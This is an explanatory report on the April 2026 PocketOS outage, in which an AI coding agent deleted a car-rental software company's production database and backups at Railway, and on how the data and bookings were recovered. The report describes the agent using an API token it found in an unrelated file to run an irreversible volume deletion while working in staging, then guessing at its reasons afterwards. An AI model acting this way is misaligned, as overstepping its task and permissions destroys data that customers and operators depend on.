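# The PocketOS outage of April 2026 and the recovery of its data

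## PocketOS, its rental customers and the deletion of 24 April 2026

PocketOS is software that car-rental businesses use to run their operations, made by a small company in Utah. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent working on the company's systems deleted the live database that the rental businesses depended on, along with the backups attached to it. By Saturday PocketOS was running again on a three-month-old copy, but its customers had no records of recent bookings when renters arrived. On Sunday evening Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems, restored the deleted data. Leib reported in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026) for ABC News that PocketOS's founder and Railway had both confirmed the restoration. Farrant, in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) for Euronews, dates the founder's confirmation to Monday, perhaps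 only because of the time difference between Utah and Europe.

Most of what the public knows about the deletion comes from two posts. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* on X on Saturday 25 April, before the data was recovered, and it drew more than 6.8 million views in four days. Railway gave its account on Tuesday 28 April in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog by one of its engineers, Abdelwahab.

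### The company and its software

Jeremy (Jer) Crane is the founder and chief executive of PocketOS. The company has changed its line of business, and has changed its product names more than once. Crane founded an early version, called Pocket, with Phil Wilson. TechBuzz News, a Utah business outlet, described it as a platform for selling and tracking luxury cars, and its members had registered vehicles worth $514.3 million. By October 2024 Pocket was also selling a module for managing rentals, Pocket Rentals, and it bought one of the module's users, a Utah firm that rents out Lamborghinis and Ferraris (TechBuzz News, 2024). The module later became RentalOS. On 2 April 2026, three weeks before the deletion, Pocket launched Pocket Drives, an app that lets renters book cars directly from their owners. TechBuzz News (2026) listed it alongside RentalOS, ClubOS for car clubs and AuctionOS for auctions.

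The new name caused some confusion when Crane's post spread. One reader on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, could not find a company called PocketOS and suspected a provocation. Others found the earlier names and company news items going back to 2021.

The evidence for a launch in 2020 is weaker. The App Store page for Pocket Autos' *Pocket Drives* lists PocketList Inc as the seller and has a copyright line from 2020 to 2026. A different Crane company, the property-investment platform Alta Finance, was founded in August 2020. TechBuzz News reported that it later joined forces with Pocket, so the two are easy to confuse. Crane's remark that some customers had subscribed for five years fits a start in 2020 or 2021.

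A rental business can do nearly all its daily work in PocketOS. Renters book on a website under the business's own brand. According to the software directory SourceForge, PocketOS then verifies the renter, checks insurance, takes the payment, holds the deposit, produces the rental agreement and handles check-in and check-out. It also synchronises calendars with Turo, a large car-sharing marketplace, to prevent double bookings. Staff can see the fleet's schedule on a timeline, assign drivers to deliver cars and look up a customer's invoices and messages. Counter staff therefore use one database to check who is coming, which car they booked and whether they have paid.

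Crane's post and the ABC News and Euronews reports do not give the number of PocketOS customers. Crane writes only that they are small businesses, some of them customers for five years and others for less than 90 days. The Pocket Drives page lists three live markets (Scottsdale, Orange County and Salt Lake City), but Pocket Drives is the marketplace for renters, so the list does not show how many businesses used RentalOS.

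### The deletion

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool that can write code and run commands by itself, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system that developers mean to keep separate from production. It encountered what Crane calls a credential mismatch, meaning that some login detail, which he does not specify, was not the one the system expected.

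The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage space at Railway that holds a database's files. It needed an API token, a secret string that lets a program give commands to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single request containing the token, the instruction "volumeDelete" and the identifier of a volume. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume that held the production database, along with the volume's backups. Crane says this took nine seconds.

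Abdelwahab reproduces the same request and agrees that the agent found the token on the user's machine, so the two companies do not dispute the central steps. Why the agent chose that volume is much less certain. When Crane asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's identifier. Crane calls this a confession. Several readers on Hacker News objected to the word, and they had a point, because a language model asked to explain itself generates a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, not a log of what led to the command. Crane's post does not establish that staging and production used a single volume, as one commenter assumed, and the agent may equally have picked the wrong volume out of two. The request does not settle the question, since it identifies the volume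 by a string of characters and does not include an environment.

Crane's first complaint is that the API deleted the volume on request with no safeguard, not even a prompt to type the word DELETE. Programmers on Hacker News answered that APIs exist so that programs can act without a person at the keyboard, and that an agent trying to delete a volume would have supplied the confirmation itself. Others described interfaces that require a second step, or that block deletion of a resource until someone turns off its protection. If the first group is right about how agents behave, an extra prompt would have added little protection, and the important question is whether the token should have had permission to delete a volume.

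### What the token could reach

Crane had created the token only to add and remove custom web domains with Railway's command-line tool. He writes that there was no warning when he created it that it could also delete production volumes, and that he would never have stored it had he known. He also writes that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted by operation, environment or resource, and that every one of them is "effectively root", a reference to the administrator account that can do anything on a computer.

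Railway disputes this. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access:

- an account token opens everything the account holder can reach;
- a workspace token opens one team's workspace;
- a project token opens a single project and can be confined to one environment within it;
- OAuth, a system for outside applications, grants the permissions that a user has approved.

PocketOS's token was an account token, the type with the broadest access. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design played a part, because the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and the easiest option gave more access than the work required. Railway's *Public API*, the company's reference for programmers, gives this some support. On the page for account and workspace tokens, a user who selects "No workspace" gets the broadest type.

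The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a token can be limited both in where it works and in what it can do there. Crane is wrong about the first kind of limit. Project tokens were in use about two years before the deletion, when a customer, pascal, asked how to get one to work in the Railway support forum thread *API key with restricted scope?*. The thread also helps explain why someone might never have come across them. Pascal's requests kept failing, and Railway's staff twice suggested using an account token instead. Pascal eventually worked out that project tokens needed a different header, which the documentation didn't mention, and sent Railway a correction that it later adopted.

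The record supports Crane on what a token may do. Some months before the deletion, another customer, bfkazmierczak, asked Railway in *Feature Request* for tokens that could not perform destructive actions. In August 2026 a third customer, dimau, wanted a read-only token to prevent the same danger PocketOS had met, and the accepted answer in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* was that Railway had none. Railway's reference describes no way to limit a token to particular actions, except through OAuth.

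Abdelwahab writes that "the right scope existed" but does not name it. A project token limited to staging should not have been able to delete a production volume. But Crane's token was for managing domains, and the domains that renters visit presumably belong to production. A project token for production would have given access to the environment that held the database, with no documented setting to allow domain changes but forbid deletions. The deletion might still have failed, because pascal found that Railway refused project tokens some queries even inside their own environment, and it may treat volumeDelete the same way. A narrower token would therefore have reduced the danger to PocketOS's other projects, but it is unclear whether it would have saved this database.

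### Backups, soft deletes and the two measures of recovery

A backup is a copy of data that someone can use to restore the original. Railway's customers can schedule backups of a volume, and Railway's *Backups* says the service keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly backups for 27 days and monthly backups for 89 days. Each backup shares unchanged data with the volume and with other backups, so it takes up additional space only for data that differs.

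A soft delete postpones erasure for a set period so that the owner can cancel it, but it makes no copy of the data. In April 2026, Railway already gave users who deleted a volume through its dashboard 48 hours to cancel, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. When a customer, sungkhum, asked about the incident in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, Railway's staff explained that the agent's request had reached a command without the grace period, and that the company had since added one.

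Engineers judge a recovery by its recovery time, which is how long the service takes to work again, and its recovery point, which is the moment the restored data dates from. Anything the business recorded after that moment is missing. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for users of the Postgres database program, advises customers to rehearse a restoration and write down both measures, with the recovery point given as the age of the copy.

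Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rental business takes one booking an hour, day and night. It makes a backup at midnight, loses its database at 4 p.m. and is working again at 6 p.m. Its recovery time is two hours and its recovery point is midnight, so it loses the 16 bookings made between midnight and 4 p.m. If the newest surviving backup were 90 days older, the recovery time could still be two hours, but the business would lose 2,176 bookings. If the deletion were soft, the owner could cancel it and keep every booking made up to 4 p.m.

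PocketOS recovered in two steps. An interim restore had the software working by Saturday, but its recovery point was about three months back, so PocketOS was still missing three months of reservations. The full restore had a longer recovery time, lasting until Sunday evening, but on Abdelwahab's account it returned all the data.

The three-month gap arose because deleting the volume also deleted the newer backups. A volume-level backup from midnight could restore prices scrambled by a faulty update at noon, because the update would leave the volume and its backups in place. More frequent backups would therefore have reduced the data PocketOS lost after a faulty update, but they would not have helped on 24 April, because they would have been deleted with the volume.

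Railway had warned in its list of caveats that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups". Crane quotes the warning in his post and complains that the company had buried it. His claim that such backups protect against no failure that matters is too strong, as the case of the faulty update shows, but he is right about deletion. Railway itself says in its Postgres guide that only offsite logical dumps survive once a volume or project is gone. A logical dump is a file containing the database's contents, which its owner can store anywhere and load into a new database. The guide's sample file is dated July 2026, so the guide is not evidence of what Railway was telling customers in April.

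The guide suggests sending dumps to a separate storage bucket at Railway or to a store outside Railway. After PocketOS's experience, the outside store looks safer. An account token can perform any action open to the account holder, so the same stray token might also reach a bucket in that account. It would not reach a store at another provider with its own password kept off the developer's machine. Commenters on Hacker News cited the "3-2-1" rule, which calls for three copies of the data on two kinds of storage, with one copy offsite. One commenter also pointed to a Google database service that can keep backups for some days after a customer deletes the database.

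Railway says it keeps offsite disaster backups for its own emergencies, whether or not a customer has set up any. On Saturday, Crane did not know whether these backups could help him. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

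## The founder's account of the weekend outage

Most of Crane's post is about Cursor and Railway. A few short paragraphs near the end describe the rental businesses' weekend, and they are the main public account of it.

### Saturday at the rental counters

On Saturday morning, Crane wrote, renters were arriving to pick up vehicles and the businesses "don't have records of who those customers are". Reservations from the previous three months were gone, along with "new customer signups". That phrase could refer to businesses that had joined PocketOS or to renters who had registered with a rental business, and the deletion would have removed both. Crane had spent the entire day helping his customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

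The restored database dated from three months before the deletion, in late January. A renter who had reserved in early January for the last weekend of April should still have been in it, but few people book a car that far ahead, so most of the renters at the counter on Saturday were probably missing. A reservation made in December and cancelled in March would have appeared as active, and a car booked in April for that weekend would have looked free. Most records of who had which car, and when it was due back, would also have been missing because they were created after January. Crane doesn't report these complications, but they follow from what the businesses keep in PocketOS.

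The effect on each business depended on when it had joined. One that had subscribed for five years still had its account and was missing only the last three months of records. One that had joined within the past 90 days had no account in the restored database, so its staff presumably could not log in. Stripe, which processes PocketOS's payments, kept billing these newer customers for their subscriptions. Crane expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to fix. All bookings from the Pocket Drives app may also have been missing, since the app had launched only three weeks earlier and the backup dated from January. Crane does not mention the app, and it may have used a different database.

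### How far the account can be trusted

Crane was in a good position to know all this. He runs the company, was dealing with the rental businesses himself, and wrote within about a day of the deletion. He would also have had little reason to invent details that embarrassed PocketOS, above all that its newest usable backup was three months old and that paying customers were missing from its records. Railway had an obvious interest in correcting him, and Abdelwahab disputes his account of the token but not his account of the disruption.

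The size of the disruption is harder to judge. Crane had contacted legal counsel, was inviting reporters to write to him, and was urging Railway's other customers to reconsider using it, and serious harm to small businesses would have helped him in each of these efforts. A Hacker News reader said that X pays users according to the attention their posts attract, and thought this might also explain the dramatic tone. A user named jeremyccrane, apparently Crane, replied that PocketOS just wanted people to know.

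Some of Crane's wording is loose. He writes that some five-year subscribers "literally cannot operate their businesses without us", and later in the same post that "Customers are operational, with significant data gaps". He also writes that within ten minutes of the deletion he had used X to alert Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and its head of solutions, whom he names only as Mahmoud. Cooper answered that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", but further down Crane complains that the chief executive has not personally responded in public. He may have meant that Cooper had said nothing after that first reply, but anyone who read only the complaint would think Cooper had never replied publicly.

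Crane's claim that "every single one" of his customers was doing emergency manual work is plausible, because he describes a single production database, and its deletion would have affected all the businesses at once. But he does not say how the workload varied between them. A firm with two cars to hand over on Saturday would have had a much easier day than one with forty.

No rental business or renter appears to have spoken on the record, and there seem to be no published figures for lost bookings, lost revenue or the number of PocketOS customers. The outage could have affected a handful of rental counters or hundreds. PocketOS could probably narrow this down by counting the pick-ups scheduled for that Saturday and Sunday, which are in the database if the full restore returned everything, as Railway says it did.

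### Where the 30 hours came from

The best-known number from the weekend, apart from the nine seconds, is 30 hours. Crane's subtitle begins "A 30-hour timeline", and he writes in the post that it is "now 30+ hours since the deletion". He was counting the time from the deletion to when he wrote the post, not the full length of the outage, which was still going on.

Many reports nevertheless treated the figure as a duration. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026) reported that systems were offline for more than 30 hours. The British technology magazine Computing wrote of "a 30-hour outage" in *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. So did the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor.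 The entry's summary is labelled "AI generated". Leib, more loosely, described a business thrown into chaos for 30 hours.

Thirty hours overstates how long the software was down, since it was working again, on old data, before Crane finished writing. The recent bookings stayed missing until at least Sunday evening, well past the thirtieth hour.

Even as a count of elapsed time, 30 hours is hard to reconcile with the rest of the post. Each post on X has an ID number that encodes when it was created. A FreeBSD Forums thread under Crane's full title, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, reproduces the post's address, which contains the ID 2048103471019434248. Dividing that by 4,194,304 (2 to the power of 22) gives about 488.3 billion, the number of milliseconds from the zero point of X's numbering in November 2010 to the post's creation. Crane therefore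 posted it at 18:14:54 UTC on 25 April, or about 12:15 p.m. on Saturday in Utah.

Crane places the deletion on "yesterday afternoon", and near the end of the post he again speaks of "one Friday afternoon". If afternoon means noon to 6 p.m. in Utah, then the deletion came between 18¼ and 24¼ hours before the post:

- from 6 p.m. on Friday to 12:15 p.m. on Saturday is 18¼ hours;
- from noon on Friday to 12:15 p.m. on Saturday is 24¼ hours.

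Even if Crane had been on the East Coast, where noon comes two hours earlier, the longer figure would be only 26¼ hours. For 30 hours to have passed, the agent would have had to delete the volume at 6:15 on Friday morning, Utah time.

Crane may have posted a first version at 12:15 and added to it later. Thirty hours after a Friday afternoon falls between 6 p.m. and midnight on Saturday, and his remark about having spent "the entire day" helping customers fits the evening better than just after noon. Any such change came before 10:54 a.m. on Sunday in Utah, because a copy of the post from that time on Rentry, a text-sharing site, already includes the 30 hours. Crane may instead have miscounted, which would be understandable given that he said he was barely sleeping. Either way, "30+ hours" is too rough to use as a measurement.

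### From the deletion to the recovery

Crane does not say when the interim restore happened. If he never edited the post, the restore had happened by 12:15 p.m. on Saturday, at most 24¼ hours after the deletion. If he did edit it, the only firm limit comes from the Rentry copy, which puts the restore within 47 hours of the deletion. An edit at around the thirtieth hour would mean the restore happened before then.

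The founder says that on Saturday morning the businesses were missing the last three months of reservations, rather than all of them, which suggests that the older records were already back when the first renters arrived. But he may have been describing the morning using what he knew by the afternoon. PocketOS could therefore have been completely down for a few hours on Friday or for most of a day.

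The end of the weekend is easier to date. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's post announcing that Cooper had just messaged him to say Railway had recovered the data. The post is dated Monday, 27 April, but Leib puts the announcement on Sunday. Both are right if the date is in UTC and Crane posted between 6 p.m. and midnight on Sunday in Utah, when it was already Monday in UTC. In that case, the interval was between 48 hours (6 p.m. on Friday to 6 p.m. on Sunday) and 60 hours (noon on Friday to midnight on Sunday).

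Crane made his announcement when he learned that the data was safe. The rental businesses may have waited longer to see their bookings, because PocketOS first had to put the recovered database back into service. Crane does not say when it did, but it had done so by Tuesday 28 April, when Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was "back up with all their data".

| Event | Time in Utah | Time since the deletion | Source |
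|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes the volume | Friday 24 April, afternoon | 0 | Crane |
| Crane alerts Railway on X | Friday afternoon | within 10 minutes | Crane |
| Interim restore | not stated | at most 24¼ hours, or 47 if Crane edited the post | Crane |
| Renters arrive and businesses lack their records | Saturday 25 April, morning | less than 24 hours | Crane |
| Crane's post goes up | Saturday, 12:15 p.m. | 18¼ to 24¼ hours | number of the post on X |
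| Crane announces the full restore | Sunday 26 April, 6 p.m. to midnight | 48 to 60 hours | Leib and Tom's Hardware |
| Railway reports PocketOS back with all its data | Tuesday 28 April | 78 to 108 hours | Abdelwahab |

These figures assume that Crane was on Utah time, which seems likely for a Utah company. An error of an hour or two would not change the overall conclusions. Unless Crane edited the post, PocketOS was completely down for at most about a day. Its customers then worked without their recent records until at least two days after the deletion.

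### The notice on PocketOS's website

PocketOS also posted a notice on its website, and a Hacker News reader copied out the text. The company attributed a major outage to "an infrastructure incident at one of our service providers", said it was working with the provider's team on recovery, and promised its next update "by 10:00a pst".

The reader who quoted the notice called it wrong because, as Crane himself had written, PocketOS's own tooling had started the outage. The objection is fair. Railway's system had carried out a valid command from PocketOS's own agent, whereas most people would take an infrastructure incident to mean something like a failed disk or a power cut in a data centre. One can still defend the notice on a narrow reading, since the volume was at Railway and Railway's system deleted it.

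The text that the reader copied does not mention missing data, which was the more serious omission for a rental business. Staff who opened PocketOS on Saturday and saw a schedule needed to know that it dated from January, and they would not have learned that from the notice.

The businesses may have heard from Crane directly that an AI agent had deleted their records, since he was helping them rebuild their bookings. He was later franker about the cause. PC Gamer quotes his reply to someone who accused him of blaming everyone except PocketOS: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." He added that PocketOS had "owned it with our customers all weekend" and that he had been up for two days straight, which fits an interval of 48 to 60 hours. He was answering a critic and does not say what PocketOS told its customers, or when, so his reply is weak evidence that they knew on Saturday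 about the AI agent's role.

The timing of the notice is also puzzling. The reader had already seen Crane's post, so the comment dates from after 12:15 p.m. on Saturday in Utah, when it was already past 10 a.m. Pacific time. Either PocketOS had let its own deadline pass without changing the notice, or the promised update was due on Sunday or later. In the second case, the company would still have been announcing a major outage after Crane had described its customers as operational. Both descriptions could be honest, because an engineer might consider software that opens normally to be working even if the loss of three months of reservations makes it nearly useless to staff at a rental counter.

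## Rebuilding bookings from an old backup, Stripe, calendars and email

PocketOS got its software running again by loading a copy of its database from late January. Crane does not say where PocketOS had kept the copy. It was presumably not one of the backups attached to the deleted volume, because he says those were all deleted too. It could have been a dump on a developer's computer or an old copy made for testing.

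The copy gave the longer-standing businesses back their cars, prices and earlier renters, but its data ended in January. For everything since, Crane and his customers relied on Stripe, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) and TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* list the same three sources. All three articles draw on Crane's post, so his account is the only evidence for this method. It is easy to believe, since anyone in his position would look there first.

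### Three kinds of error

An old copy of a database differs from the lost original in three ways:

- records created since the copy are missing;
- records changed since the copy are out of date;
- records deleted since the copy reappear.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rental firm had 60 reservations in the January copy. Over the next three months it deleted 5, changed 10 and added 200. When the agent deleted the volume, the firm had 60 − 5 + 200 = 255 reservations. After the interim restore, its staff would see 60, of which 45 were correct. The 200 missing reservations would cause the most trouble on Saturday, but the 15 wrong ones would be harder to notice because they would look the same on screen as the 45 correct ones.

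A booking made in November could be wrong in the old backup if the renter had changed it in March. Tom's Hardware wrote that the gaps were "all limited to the interim period", but that is true only of missing records.

Outside records are better at exposing some of these errors than others. A payment with no matching reservation suggests that one is missing. An outdated reservation would still match a payment, so staff would have to compare the details to find the mistake. If the backup had restored a cancelled reservation, there might be a record of a refund, but if the renter had paid nothing in advance, there might be no trace of the cancellation.

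The errors would extend to the rest of the database. A car sold in March would be listed in the fleet again, and an employee who left in February would be able to log in again. Automatic payments carry a greater risk. SourceForge lists automated charges, refunds and deposit holds among PocketOS's functions, and if the old copy still marked a February rental as unpaid, the software might charge the renter a second time. Engineers can prevent this by pausing automatic payments before they give customers access to the old copy. Crane does not mention whether PocketOS did.

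### January's data and April's software

A database stores its contents in tables, each with its own columns. Programmers change this structure as they add features, usually with small scripts called migrations, and the database keeps a list of the migrations it has already run. A copy from January has the structure that was in use then, but the program PocketOS was running on 24 April was written for the structure in use in April.

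As a hypothetical example, suppose PocketOS had added a column in March for the address where a driver should deliver the car. When the April program queried the restored database for that address, the database would return an error, and the page showing the booking might not load. The database's structure very likely changed in some way over those three months, because the company was adding products.

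PocketOS could have solved this in two ways. One was to update the old data by running the missing migrations in order. Most should have worked, since they had worked on the same records before, but the scripts would not include any corrections a programmer had made by hand.

The wrong command at this stage can destroy the copy. In *Data lost*, another Railway customer, qavaeat, reported that a production database had lost its data after they ran "prisma migrate dev", a command from a popular tool for managing migrations. They believed the tool had detected a mismatch between its migration history and the live database and had reset the database, emptying the tables of users, orders and payments. An old backup does not necessarily cause such a mismatch, because its list of migrations is as old as its structure. But PocketOS had only one usable copy left, so it had good reason to experiment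 on a duplicate.

The other way was to go back to the January version of the program. DBOS, which sells a system for running such programs, says on its page *Database Application Disaster Recovery Made Easy* that a customer can restore the exact version of an application from a past moment together with its data. The January program would fit the January data, but PocketOS would lose three months of improvements and repairs. It would also record the weekend's new bookings in an obsolete structure and have to convert them later. Crane does not say which route he took, but he writes that customers were operational, so one of them must have worked.

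### What each outside source holds

Rental firms need a lot of information about each booking. One rental-agreement program in the Microsoft Store, for example, has fields for the driver's personal details and licence, the car, the odometer and fuel readings at pick-up and return, the insurance, the daily price, the deposit, extra services, the total owed, and the time and place of pick-up and return. Stripe, calendars and emails each hold only a few of these details.

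**Stripe.** A payment record shows the amount, the date and whether the payment succeeded, and it usually identifies the payer by name or email address. It doesn't have to show which car the payment was for, but developers can add such details in notes called metadata. If PocketOS had stored the car, rental dates and booking number there, Stripe would have held almost a second reservation list. Crane does not say what PocketOS stored there, but his customers also needed calendars and emails, which suggests that the payment records were not enough.

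One booking can also produce several payments. Stripe's *How to start a vehicle rental business* advises firms to keep the rental charge separate from the deposit hold, and to charge separately for extensions and extras. Staff rebuilding a booking would have to find all of these and group them correctly. A payment history is sorted by payment date, not pick-up date, so a renter due on Saturday morning might have paid on any day since January. A renter who had agreed to pay at the counter would not appear in it.

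**Calendars.** Calendar entries are in order of rental date, which made them the best place to start on Saturday morning. However, an entry may contain little information. Levy Electric's *Car Sharing*, a help page for a different rental platform, describes calendar synchronisation as a way to share a car's availability with other platforms. An entry for that purpose only has to show when the car is taken, so it can leave out the renter's name.

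Bookings that came from Turo were probably the easiest to recover. According to promotional text carried by SalesNexus, PocketOS's rental module automatically imports an operator's Turo bookings. The originals therefore stayed at Turo, unaffected by the deletion, and the business could look them up there. The promotional text appears to date from January 2026, about the same time as the backup, so businesses that connected their calendars later may have had to reconnect them.

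Bookings made on a business's own website would appear in an outside calendar only if PocketOS also sent its bookings out. If it did, the first synchronisation after the interim restore would have sent out January's version of the schedule, and the outside calendar might then have removed the entries for every booking made since. Turo could have offered those cars to new renters. To be sure of keeping those entries as evidence, a business would have needed to save its calendar before PocketOS came back.

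A confirmation email normally gives the renter's name, the dates, the car and the price, so it is a fuller record than the Stripe or calendar entry. It is also the only one of the three that a renter is likely to bring to the counter. But it describes the booking as it stood when the software sent it. If the renter later changed the dates, the first email still looks valid, and staff may not know to look for a second one.

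Some rental programs also email the contract. Car Rental Solutions' *Car Rental Software Features* describes a system that captures the renter's signature electronically and sends out the signed agreement. PocketOS also produces digital agreements, but its public descriptions don't make clear whether it emails them.

### One invented booking, field by field

The following booking is invented, and so are the assumptions about what PocketOS recorded outside its own database.

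On 10 March, Maya Ortiz reserves a convertible on a rental firm's website. She will collect it at 9 a.m. on Saturday 25 April and return it at 9 a.m. on Tuesday 28 April. The three days cost $600, at $200 a day. She pays $150 in advance, and the firm will place a $500 deposit hold on her card at the counter. The next day she passes the licence check and signs the agreement online. On 12 April she adds a fourth day and pays the extra $200 at once. PocketOS updates the calendar but sends no new confirmation.

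Her total is therefore $800, of which she has paid $350 and still owes $450. The January copy has no record of the booking, but it lists the convertible if the firm already owned it by then, perhaps with the right daily price.

| Field | Stripe | Calendar | Confirmation email | What the renter or the business must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renter: Maya Ortiz | name or email address | perhaps nothing | name and email address | proof of identity |
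| Dates: 25 to 29 April | dates of payment only | correct | 25 to 28 April, out of date | her confirmation of the return date |
| Vehicle: convertible | nothing, unless PocketOS added it | correct, if each car has its own calendar | correct | a check that the car is there |
| Deposit: $500, not yet held | nothing | nothing | the amount | a hold on her card |
| Balance: $450 | $350 paid | nothing | original price of $600 | a new calculation |
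| Licence check: passed | nothing | nothing | nothing | her licence, and a new check |
| Signed agreement | nothing | nothing | a copy, if PocketOS attaches one | otherwise, a new signature |

Accurate records can combine to give a wrong balance. An employee who takes the price from the email and the payments from Stripe will calculate $600 − $350 = $250, which is $200 too little. The second payment suggests that something changed, but it could equally be for a child seat or delivery. Only the calendar shows that the rental now lasts four days, so the correct balance is $800 − $350 = $450.

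None of the three sources can replace the licence check. The firm can repeat it at the counter, since Ortiz will have her licence with her, but other renters have to wait while it does. The insurance check, which SourceForge also lists among PocketOS's functions, might take even longer if it depends on an insurer who does not answer on a Saturday. A firm could hand over the car without the check, but it would be risking the car.

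Ortiz is also an easy case because she is standing at the counter. The firm would have to call or write to a renter due the following week to get the same answers. For a car that had gone out on Thursday, it would need to find the return date and the fuel and odometer readings at pickup. Unless the signed agreement survived somewhere, those readings might be unavailable until the full restore.

### Subscribers without accounts

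Apart from the problem with renters' bookings, Stripe was still billing the newest rental businesses to subscribe to PocketOS, although their accounts were missing from the restored database. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks.

Finding the affected businesses should not have taken long. Hacklines' *How we reconciled app users with Stripe and prevented financial losses* gives a developer's script for a similar task. It requests customer records from Stripe in batches of up to 100 and saves each customer's email address, Stripe identifier, metadata and subscriptions, including whether each subscription is active. The developer then compares this list with the accounts in the app's own database. At PocketOS, the same comparison would have shown which businesses had an active subscription but no account, and so needed one.

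The comparison would also have turned up restored accounts that were out of date, which a script that checked only for missing accounts would overlook. A business that had cancelled in February would have an account again but no active subscription, and one that had changed plans would be back on its old plan.

Repairing the accounts was the slower part. Stripe could supply a new customer's name, email address and plan, but not its cars, prices, staff logins or booking website settings. PocketOS would have had to set these up again with each business, attach the existing subscription to avoid charging the business twice, and perhaps refund the days when it could not log in. Crane does not say how many customers had joined since January, so it is unclear whether this would really have taken weeks.

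A smaller case on Railway's support forum shows why restoring another backup would not have been simple. In *Missing user account from database*, nathanlively described a customer who could not log in to SubAligner, an audio app. The customer had an active subscription in Stripe but no record in the app's user table. The developer had weekly backups, and the customer had last logged in a month earlier, so an old backup might have contained the account. But loading that backup over the live database would have deleted the many accounts created since.

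Crane's estimate, which he made on Saturday, covered only the Stripe accounts, but Cyber Security News applied it to the whole recovery. The full restore on Sunday evening should have removed most of the problem, because the newer businesses' accounts came back with the rest of the data. The remaining problems would have been any refunds PocketOS had given and any replacement accounts it had created over the weekend, which were now duplicates.

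### Two databases on Sunday evening

After the full restore, PocketOS needed parts of two databases. The recovered database contained everything up to the deletion, or close to it, but nothing from the weekend. The interim database contained January's records and the weekend's work.

The recovered database already contained some of the bookings the staff had re-entered over the weekend. Only the interim database had the new reservations, cancellations, agreements signed again at the counter, and the record of which cars had gone out. If PocketOS switched to the recovered database without adding these, Ortiz's convertible would appear never to have left, and Stripe would show a $500 hold that matched nothing in PocketOS. If it copied every weekend entry across, she would have two bookings for the same car.

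A computer cannot always identify two such entries as the same booking. Many databases number their records in order, and an old copy continues from the last number it contains. If the last reservation in the January copy was number 5,000, Ortiz's original booking in March might have been number 6,240, and the one staff re-entered in the interim database on Saturday might have been 5,018. In the recovered database, 5,018 would belong to someone who rented a car in February, so matching by number would attach her pick-up to a stranger's rental. Systems that give each record a long random identifier avoid this collision, but they would still treat her two entries as separate bookings.

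A safer method is to use the January copy as a baseline:

1. Compare the interim database with the January copy, which isolates what changed over the weekend.
2. For each change, search the recovered database for the same renter, car and pick-up time.
3. If there is no match, add the entry as a new booking with a new number.
4. If there is a match, keep the recovered booking and add what happened over the weekend, such as the pick-up and the deposit hold.
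5. Where the two versions disagree, ask the business.

The first step matters because the interim database, though newer by date, held mostly older data. Always preferring the interim version would have overwritten April's records with January's.

Some conflicts would remain however carefully PocketOS did this. Suppose a renter had booked a car in April for the first weekend of May. The car looked free in the interim database, so a second renter could have booked it on Sunday for the same weekend. Combining the two databases would reveal two genuine reservations for the same car, and the business would have to find another car or disappoint one of the renters.

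How PocketOS merged the two databases is not public. Abdelwahab's statement that the customer had all its data back most naturally refers to the data the agent had deleted, so it doesn't establish what happened to the weekend's entries. Tom's Hardware reported that the deleted data was back "apparently in full", and PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reported that things were back to normal. Neither article mentions merging, and neither does Leib, who interviewed Crane on the Tuesday after the restore. PC Gamer also writes that Railway had recovered "a more recent backup". If that backup was some hours old when the agent deleted the data, PocketOS would still have needed Stripe, calendars and emails to rebuild the bookings made in those hours.

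PocketOS probably still had the interim database to work from. A reply in the Railway forum thread *PostgreSQL data recovery* says that restoring an ordinary Railway backup creates a new volume and keeps the previous one, disconnected. Railway's *Point-in-time recovery* describes a similar arrangement for a different feature, in which the restored database starts beside the original and leaves it untouched. Railway may have handled PocketOS's emergency differently, but it had no obvious reason to erase the interim copy. Neither procedure merges the restored data with the existing data. Replit, another hosting company, doesn't merge them either, and instead switches the customer to the backup's data. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, the data in use until then survives, but customers need help from support staff to get it back.

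A case from the same week suggests how long a merge can take. On 28 April, LootLocker, a company that runs online services for video games, found that a small amount of recent data had not reached its new database during a move. The service recovered in about three hours, but the company spent the next two days adding the missing records piecemeal, and it could not fully rule out further losses. Unlike LootLocker, PocketOS also had to deal with duplicates and contradictions, but it had only about two days of entries to sort through, and the businesses had typed in many of those themselves. A firm that had handed over five cars that weekend may have found it quickest to re-enter the five pick-ups by hand in the recovered database on Monday.

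## Railway's account of the full restore, checked against its support records

Railway restored the deleted data about half an hour after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, took charge on Sunday evening. Cooper told Leib that his team restored PocketOS's backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Crane gave ABC News the same figure, but told The Register, a British technology news site, that it took up to an hour.

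### Half an hour of work after two days of waiting

A restore of 30 to 60 minutes is only one or two per cent of the 48 to 60 hours between the deletion and Crane's announcement that the data was safe. Cooper attributes much of the wait to a mistake in Railway's support team, where an engineer thought the matter was already being handled and the ticket lapsed for more than 24 hours. If it lapsed for only a little longer than that, roughly another day remains unexplained.

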